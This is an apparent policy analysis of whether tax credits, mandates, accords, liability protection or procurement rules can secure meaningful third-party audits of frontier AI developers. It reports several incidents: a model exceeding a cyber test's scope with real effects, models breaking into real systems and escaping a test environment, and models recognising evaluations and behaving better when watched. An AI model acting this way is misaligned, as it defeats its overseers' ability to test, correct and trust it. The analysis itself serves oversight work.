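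A year later, *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reported that 155 student investigators had looked for these documents at 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 (4.6%) and notices to applicants from 13.

The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because employers had wide discretion over whether it applied to them. Under the city's rules, a tool is covered only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that treats the score as one factor among several can decide that it needs no audit, and nobody outside the company can see how much weight the score gets. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". An employer whose audit showed bias would also have had a good reason to decide that the law did not apply.

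The state comptroller reviewed New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025 and criticised the responsible city department for handling complaints poorly and doing little investigation of its own, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". The department had checked 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors found 17, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance guide from risktemplate-site.pages.dev. The department has agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations.

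A New York employer saves money by deciding that the law does not cover it, but an AI developer would earn a tax credit by showing that it qualifies, so far more than 4.6% of eligible developers might take part. Developers would still stretch vague definitions to qualify, as companies have with research credits. The comptroller's review and the carbon capture credit, which the IRS granted to companies without an approved plan, both show that officials can overlook a missing document if nobody is assigned to check for it.

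### Policies in practice and security controls

A developer can intend to follow its own policy and still fail to. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic used that report, which describes how dangerous it considers its own models, to disclose an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that block dangerous requests. The company had not noticed the gap earlier, and it then revised its past rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons.

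An auditor might have found this gap by comparing the policy with the live service, provided that the sample included the right filter, but would have missed it by reading only the policy. This kind of check suits a tax credit fairly well because whether the filter ran is a matter of fact, and a second auditor with the same records should reach the same answer.

Security controls require a more active test. In spring 2026, METR published the results of a test in which one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring and securing AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. The tester found several new vulnerabilities. These are hard to dispute, but finding none in three weeks would have been much weaker evidence that the systems were secure, because a more skilled or patient attacker might have succeeded.

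A legislator could tie the tax credit to repairs. Developers would have until a deadline to fix every serious weakness the auditor found, and a second tester would confirm the repairs. Denying the credit to any developer with a serious vulnerability would exclude everyone or encourage auditors to stop looking, because every large system has weaknesses. A credit for repairs would pay for a change in security that the auditor had seen, though some developers would have made the same repairs without the money.

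### Test results and models that recognise tests

Tests of a model's behaviour are attractive as a basis for a credit because auditors can repeat them exactly. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported on a test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. AISI had deliberately connected the model to the internet, and Anthropic had switched off its usual safeguards against hacking. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations.

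The result depended on how many times AISI ran the test. If the model misbehaves in 9 of every 43 runs on average, an auditor who runs the test five times has a 31% chance of seeing nothing wrong. An auditor needs about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that appears once in a thousand runs. A law that required a clean test without specifying the number of runs would reward developers whose auditors ran the test only a few times.

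More runs don't help if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI both found that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but they disagree about why. The newer models may have been trained better, or they may have been more aware of being evaluated. In its November 2026 system card, a document about a model's abilities and risks, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being tested, a finding quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026). The *Risk Report* (2026) from Anthropic also lists as a limitation that Anthropic's models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes.

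A credit that depends on test results could therefore pay for an improvement that exists only in tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of tests and in 20% of similar situations in ordinary use, and the standard allows 12%. Its successor recognises half of the tests and never misbehaves in those, but otherwise misbehaves as often as before. Its measured rate falls to 10%, so the developer earns the credit, while customers see no change. This can happen without any cheating, just as refiners could pass an honest furnace test with coal that cut emissions much less at a power station.

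The credit could make the problem worse. A developer with $50 million at stake has a reason to keep training the model until it passes, and that training may teach it to do well in the tests rather than to behave safely in general. Auditors can reduce this risk by keeping their tests secret, changing them often, and comparing the results with records of how the model behaves in real work.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

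Reviewers have also tried to assess the most ambitious finding, that overall risk is low. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, assesses Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against human intentions. The three reviewers worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication and redact any part of the review. It redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions before publication.

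METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or training. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples in the internal version that Anthropic had withheld from the public, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

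METR did not issue a pass or a fail, and the result would have depended on how a law phrased the question.

| Condition for the credit | Likely result from METR's findings |
|---|---|
| The auditor thinks that the risk is probably low | Pass |
| The developer's evidence shows that the risk is low | Fail |
| Safeguards and training are what keep the risk low | Fail |
| The developer's methods would reveal a high risk | Fail |

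The only condition Anthropic would have met is a poor reason to give it a tax credit. If risk is low because a model isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the credit rewards the developer for a limitation it is working to remove. A company with a weaker model and no safety team could qualify more easily.

In an earlier review, from May 2026, METR also agreed with a developer's conclusion but had doubts about the evidence for it. Anthropic had argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, partly on the basis of a small staff survey in which it had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's report alone. It agreed only because other evidence had appeared since the model's release, including the results of METR's own tests.

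Even with better access, auditors have found the evidence hard to interpret. In the autumn METR investigated much more deeply how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but that they may plausibly have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the non-public evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose the redactions, but outsiders cannot check how it reached those conclusions. A tax authority would need the unredacted version, as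 would a court if the developer appealed.

Passing an audit is much weaker evidence of safety if the audit might miss a high risk. Suppose one developer in five poses a high risk, and auditors wrongly fail 5% of the others. If the audit detects 90% of the high-risk developers, a developer that passes has a 2.6% chance of being high-risk. If it detects only 30%, that chance is 15.6%, not much lower than the 20% before the audit.

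The weaker audit would also do little to encourage safety work. In the earlier example, the credit was $50 million, there was no penalty, and real work cost $32 million more than paperwork after counting its private benefit. If developers that relied on paperwork failed the audit 90% of the time and those that did real work failed 5% of the time, relying on paperwork would lose a developer $42.5 million more of the credit on average, so real work would be more profitable. If developers that relied on paperwork failed only 30% of the time, the difference would be $12.5 million, and paperwork would be more profitable.

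Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks it is too early to talk of verification. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too imprecise to prove or disprove, and that no settled methods exist for measuring that risk. Cotra wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can judge both the developer and the investigator.

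This suggests that the government could instead give the credit to developers that grant investigators full access and let them publish their findings. A developer would get the credit whatever the verdict, so auditors would face much less pressure to be lenient. But it would also get the credit if it ignored serious faults the investigators found. The credit would therefore pay for information, and developers would need other incentives to make their systems safer.

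### What developers changed after outside reviews

The best evidence that outside scrutiny changes what developers do comes from Anthropic's search of its own records. In July 2026 the company disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, or records of what a model did. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff assembling transcripts for METR in August noticed that the scan had missed a set, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

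METR had not yet reviewed anything when Anthropic found its own mistake. Anthropic found it because it was preparing to show its records to someone else. An audit that began with the company's summary of the three incidents might have missed the fourth, so the case supports requiring developers to hand over original records.

Outside testing has also led developers to fix problems. Brundage and colleagues report that AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found safety problems that developers fixed before releasing their models. After the hacking incidents, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described a month of changes to its security and training. AISI's report and Anthropic's own discoveries both contributed to these changes, and nobody can separate their effects. AISI also no longer gives models internet access by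 default in such tests.

Other changes affected only reports, and a more accurate report helps readers but doesn't make the model safer. While METR was reviewing Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic prepared a new version. METR also expected further revisions to the report with the faulty survey count.

These cases show that outside review can lead to real safety work, but none involved a tax credit or had a comparison group, as the study of factories in Gujarat did. Four leading developers, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, took part in the pilot study behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. For companies like these, much of a credit for passing an audit could be a windfall. The credit would do more to change the behaviour of developers that have so far refused outside reviewers, if it were large enough to persuade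 them.

Audits can also do harm. All four incidents that Anthropic found took place in test environments that the same outside partner had built and mistakenly left connected to the internet. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation. A credit that led to many more of these tests would need rules for how auditors run them.

### Auditors and standards in 2026

Few people have the skills to do this work, and many of them work for the developers, which can pay far more than a non-profit can. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic began doing so with METR the following month. Akinai (2026), in a Japanese news report, writes that the team has six people. If six developers each needed a team of that size, they would need 36 specialists in total,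 or 72 if a second team repeated every audit.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to the company and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. These ties would probably disqualify an accountant from auditing a client. But METR has repeatedly published criticism of Anthropic's evidence, which one would not expect from a captured auditor. A tax credit could partly address the lack of authority if it required continued access, because a developer that shut the auditors out would then lose money.

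Auditing standards are also scarce. Brundage and colleagues found that evaluators mostly worked under individually negotiated terms. They proposed an accreditation programme with several grades of certificate, and a non-profit body, similar to the American board that oversees the auditors of listed companies, to inspect auditors and withdraw accreditation from bad ones. Both were still proposals in January 2026, so a tax credit law could not refer to an established list of accredited auditors in the way that the Energy Star programme refers to accredited laboratories.

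The United Kingdom has started at an earlier stage, by developing the auditing profession. In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* of September 2025, the government planned to have a group of experts write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework for AI auditors, as groundwork for professional certification. It also promised £11 million for new auditing methods. The roadmap covers all kinds of AI, from hiring software to medical tools, so most of the auditors it helps train will not be ready to examine a frontier developer.

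Federal plans for outside audits would draw on the same small group of specialists. If Congress offered a credit before that group had grown, it would have to either accept audits at the limited level, which rely heavily on what the developer tells the auditor, or make some developers wait for an auditor and the credit.

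## Credits compared with mandates, legal protection and penalties

If a developer fails its audit, a tax authority can only withhold the credit. Governments can also bring about audits by requiring them, persuading companies to promise them, or rewarding certified developers with non-tax benefits such as protection from lawsuits.

| Approach | Who pays | Who takes part | Cost of failing | Cost of declining |
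|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax credit | The developer, then taxpayers | Developers that expect to pass | The credit | The credit |
| Mandatory audit | The developer | Every developer above a set size | Possible fines | Fines |
| Approval before release | The developer or taxpayers | Every developer the law covers | A delayed or withdrawn model | No lawful release |
| Voluntary promise | The developer | Companies that sign | Perhaps bad publicity | Political pressure |
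| Legal protection | The developer, and victims who lose compensation | Developers with the most to lose in court | Ordinary liability | Ordinary liability |
| Government contracts | The developer, perhaps recovering the cost in its prices | Developers that sell to the government | The contracts | The contracts |

### Mandatory audits

In June 2026, US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Section 112 would require frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue to hire a licensed auditor twice a year. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, would license the auditors.

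*The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, would have the auditor check that the developer follows the law and its own published safety framework, and judge whether the framework and safeguards keep the risk of catastrophe acceptably low. Developers would have to give the auditor access to their unredacted records, staff and systems, and the auditor would report any material limits on that access.

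A developer that broke these rules could owe up to $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a new violation. Going a year without an audit could cost $365 million, more than seven times the $50 million credit in the earlier example. If real safety work cost $32 million more than paperwork, as in that example, a penalty of that size could make the real work worthwhile without a credit, as long as auditors caught at least about 9% of the developers that faked it.

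A court could set a much lower penalty, and somebody has to bring the case. The draft lets both the federal and state attorneys general sue. *Frequently Asked Questions Great American AI Act (discussion draft)* (2026), from Trahan's office, says this means the federal government "isn't a single point of failure". New York City's law on hiring software, by contrast, relied on one department, which missed most of the problems.

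The draft is more lenient towards auditors. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes that developers could choose their own licensed auditor, and that nobody could sue an auditor over a model it had audited except for wilful misconduct. Polluting factories in Gujarat also chose their own auditors, with poor results. But auditors would still risk their business under the draft, because they would lose their licence if models they had verified fell short of the risk standard. This resembles the incentive that worked in the model by Bova and colleagues, where auditors lost money for missing an unsafe developer.

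A mandate costs the government money too. The draft authorises $100 million a year for the Center, up from $15 million, though that would also cover research and standards as well as licensing. The Center could recover some of that money in fees from auditors and large developers, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Trahan's office. Six credits of $50 million each would cost $300 million a year.

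In July the sponsors turned the audit rules into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). The audits it requires depend on company size, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) from Trahan's office. Developers with revenue above $50 million that had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years would need an annual audit of whether they follow their own frameworks. Only those with revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion would also need a licensed body to judge whether their safeguards are good enough.

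This division suits what auditors can currently do, since they can check compliance with a policy much more reliably than they can measure overall risk. Assessing overall risk would remain very hard. The bill counts a risk as acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh it, so the auditor would have to estimate both the risk and the benefits.

Neither the draft nor the bill was law in early December 2026. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In late November, Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) still described the FRONTIER Act as a proposal. It also reported that Trahan had published a version that would let more protective state laws stand, while the July bill would override state rules on audits. Any bill that has not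 passed when this Congress ends in early January will lapse.

Of the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois, only the Illinois law requires third-party audits, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Virginia has told officials to study the idea.

### The power to stop a release

In June 2026, Anthropic called for a stricter system in a policy framework and an accompanying essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. The proposed tests were modelled on those the Federal Aviation Administration uses to certify aircraft. Under this proposal, the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed, according to Khan (2026) in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

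Failing such a test would cost a developer far more than losing a credit. By the earlier estimate, a six-week delay could cost a leading developer about $290 million in sales, compared with the $10 million credit in ARI's example. The developer also couldn't avoid this risk by declining the test. But a mistaken failure would cost a careful developer just as much, so the government would need more reliable tests than a credit requires. Current tests are weakest at showing how a model behaves when it doesn't detect that it's being tested, which is the most important thing to measure.

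OpenAI had published its own plan eight days earlier. It would require developers to submit models to the Center before release and hire an outside auditor every year. But the Center could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the Center missed its deadline. Khan points out that the strength of the requirement would therefore depend on the Center's staffing. The plan also doesn't settle who pays for compliance. Khan suggests that because there are only about five frontier developers, government assessors might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private ones.

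The government has already restricted access to AI models without relying on an audit law. On 12 June Anthropic announced that an export control order barred foreign nationals from using its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company found the order too complex to apply customer by customer, so it suspended access for everyone. The Cato Institute contrasts this improvised decision with light rules that companies know in advance, which it argues could help innovation.

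That gives developers a reason to accept a mandate. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk for 45 days after a preliminary finding, or for a renewable 90 days after a full one. Ignoring an order could cost $10 million a day. In return, developers would get a hearing and could appeal to the courts, and no other federal body could restrict a model on those grounds. A company that fears another order like the one in June might value this protection more than a tax credit.

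### The White House Accord

The audits most likely to happen soon depend on neither a law nor a subsidy. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that at the signing the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

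The accord originally had no deadlines, but the White House published some in early December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it aims to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

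These promises require each company to hire an auditor but not to pass the audit. The auditors have no deadline to finish, and they will arrive up to a month before the minimum standards are due. Each company also sets those standards internally, so an auditor could find that two companies had both met their standards even if one company's were much easier to meet. A company that breaks its promise risks embarrassment and the administration's displeasure, but it would not be fined.

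Even so, the accord may lead to more audits in its first year than a tax credit would. It covers most of the leading American developers, though Amazon and Microsoft, which also build AI models, are not among its six signatories. It also needs no vote in Congress and costs taxpayers almost nothing.

### Protection from lawsuits

A developer might value legal protection more than money. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that the government authorise private bodies to certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care. Developers that chose to take part would be protected from tort claims, which are lawsuits for compensation, over harm that customers cause by misusing their models. The protection would not cover claims under civil rights or consumer protection laws.

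Ball proposes certifying whole companies rather than individual models, because developers update their models almost weekly and any definition of a frontier model soon goes out of date. This would also stop a developer from submitting only its best-behaved model. The government could authorise several certifiers, which would compete on cost, methods and technical standards. The plan would need its safeguards against certifiers lowering their standards to win business. In New York's vehicle inspections, garages with more rivals nearby passed more cars that should have failed.

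The protection is worth roughly what a developer would expect to pay in damages and legal costs without it. For a developer with a 1% chance each year of losing a $5 billion case over a customer's misuse, that is about $50 million a year, the same as the credit in the earlier example. If the chance rises to 4% because models become more dangerous or courts become more willing to blame developers, the protection is worth $200 million a year, without any action by Congress. If courts would not hold developers responsible for their customers' misuse anyway, it is worth almost nothing.

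Legal protection is also worth less to a small company. A developer with $200 million in assets cannot pay a $5 billion judgment, so a 1% annual chance of losing such a case has an expected cost of at most about $2 million a year. Legal protection would therefore mainly attract rich developers.

A more valuable certificate gives developers a stronger reason to do real safety work, but only if auditors remain good at spotting fakes. With $200 million at stake and no extra penalty, real work is the better choice in the earlier example if auditors catch more than 16% of fakes, and the example assumed they catch 20%. But a developer with that much at stake can also offer more business to a lenient certifier, which could easily bring the detection rate below 16%.

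A false certificate does more harm when it grants legal protection than when it grants a tax credit. If a careless developer wrongly receives a $50 million credit, taxpayers lose $50 million. If it wrongly receives legal protection and a customer then uses its model to cause $5 billion of damage, the victims may have nobody to sue who can pay. The developer also has less reason to prevent the damage. Safeguards that halved a 1% annual chance of losing such a case would save an unprotected developer $25 million a year in expected damages but save a protected one nothing.

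A law could reduce this danger by cancelling the protection if the developer had misled its certifier. After an accident, the victims' lawyers would then have a financial incentive worth billions of dollars to examine the certificate, a check that a tax credit lacks. But this check would come too late to prevent the accident, and it would not catch an honest mistake by the certifier. OpenAI's plan, unlike Ball's, keeps developers liable for severe harms and gives them no blanket safe harbour.

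### Government contracts and penalties for false claims

A government can also buy AI services only from developers that pass an audit. OpenAI's plan includes a condition on government purchases, which Khan calls a procurement gate. A developer that makes a 30% profit on $200 million of yearly government sales could lose $60 million a year in profit if it failed the audit.

Unlike a credit for buyers, this policy doesn't subsidize purchases that customers would have made anyway. Its main drawback is weaker competition. If excluding uncertified developers raised the price of $1 billion of services by 2%, the government would pay $20 million more. The policy also gives no incentive to developers that sell only to private customers, and officials might make an exception if an uncertified company had the model they wanted most.

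Congress could combine any of these rewards with a penalty for false claims. Only developers that applied would risk the penalty, so even careful ones might not apply if they feared that an auditor would fail them by mistake.

### What a credit could still buy

The six signatories have promised to hire auditors whether or not Congress offers a credit, and the Illinois law requires the developers it covers to do so. The FRONTIER Act, if passed, would add a federal requirement. A credit for being audited would pay these companies for something they already have to do or have said they will do.

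Suppose eight developers are eligible for a $10 million credit, the six signatories and two others, and the credit persuades both of the others to take part. The government pays $80 million for two extra audits, or $40 million each. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit at the moderate level costs $1 million or more, so the government could buy the two audits directly for a small fraction of that sum. A developer can refuse even a free audit, but if the two others each needed $10 million to accept one, paying only them would cost $20 million, since the six signatories need no persuading.

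The credit would do more if it paid only for work beyond existing duties. A signatory can keep its promise by hiring an auditor it likes for a quick review. The credit could require a government-assigned auditor, deeper access, a published report and proof that the developer has fixed serious faults. Few developers would do all of this otherwise. They are more likely to be deterred by the risk of leaked secrets and bad results than by the higher fee, since even several million dollars is trivial to a company with $50 billion in revenue. A $10 million credit may not outweigh those worries.

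Developers' legal duties can also change while a credit is in force. The draft Great American AI Act would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it, while ARI wants its credit to last ten. The tax law would need to require that each claim be checked against the duties in force that year. Otherwise, the government could keep paying for audits after they became compulsory. A developer that earned a credit for voluntary audits would also have a new reason to lobby against making them compulsory.

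Smaller developers have a stronger case for help with the cost. A $1 million audit costs 2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $50 million a year, compared with 0.002% for one that takes in $50 billion. But the FRONTIER Act would require audits only of companies that had also spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, and these can presumably afford an audit. The companies that would struggle to pay are mostly below that threshold, where a credit could lead to extra audits. Many of them make losses, so the credit would have to be refundable, and a fixed grant towards the auditor's fee might be simpler.

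A credit might also keep companies in a voluntary scheme. The accord depends on the current administration's interest in it, and a company that leaves gives up nothing measurable. If the government paid each company $10 million a year and could reclaim the last three payments from any that left, leaving would cost $30 million. That might be enough to keep a company that finds its auditors a nuisance, but not one whose auditors want it to delay a model at a cost of $290 million.

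If Congress cancelled the state laws without replacing them, more of the audits the credit paid for would be ones that developers would not otherwise have commissioned. Khan warns of a similar gap in OpenAI's plan, which could override state laws before the federal tests and auditors are ready. A credit could encourage audits in the meantime, but it would need recognised auditors and standards of its own, and the gap exists because these are missing.

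### Rewards and mandates in the politics of 2026

Supporters of a credit can accept much of this and reply, as Arbel does, that a reward can pass when a mandate cannot. Some events in 2026 support them. In February the White House told Utah's senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a state bill that would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents, which is less than a federal audit mandate would require. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the state Senate. In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) attributed the lack of consensus in Washington partly to President Trump's continued opposition to regulation.

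Other events suggest that the industry and its allies won't block every mandate. Illinois passed one. The FRONTIER Act has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have asked for compulsory federal checks. Republican co-sponsor Erin Houchin, in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, cited an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. Such accidents may be changing some minds. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found lawmakers more willing to regulate AI than before, but unlikely to do it quickly. The White House was considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

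Two proposed rewards, ARI's credit and California's bill to protect certified developers, failed to pass in 2025, and no federal bill for a credit tied to an AI audit is known to have advanced since. The record shows that a federal mandate is hard to pass, but not that a credit is easier. Six companies promised audits because a president pressured them to, without offering a tax benefit.

The political argument is also weaker for a credit tied to an audit than for a plain credit for safety spending. The audit-tied credit would need many of the rules in Section 112, on licences, conflicts of interest, minimum standards and access to developers' records. If those rules could not go into a budget bill, supporters would need 60 Senate votes, as they would for a mandate.
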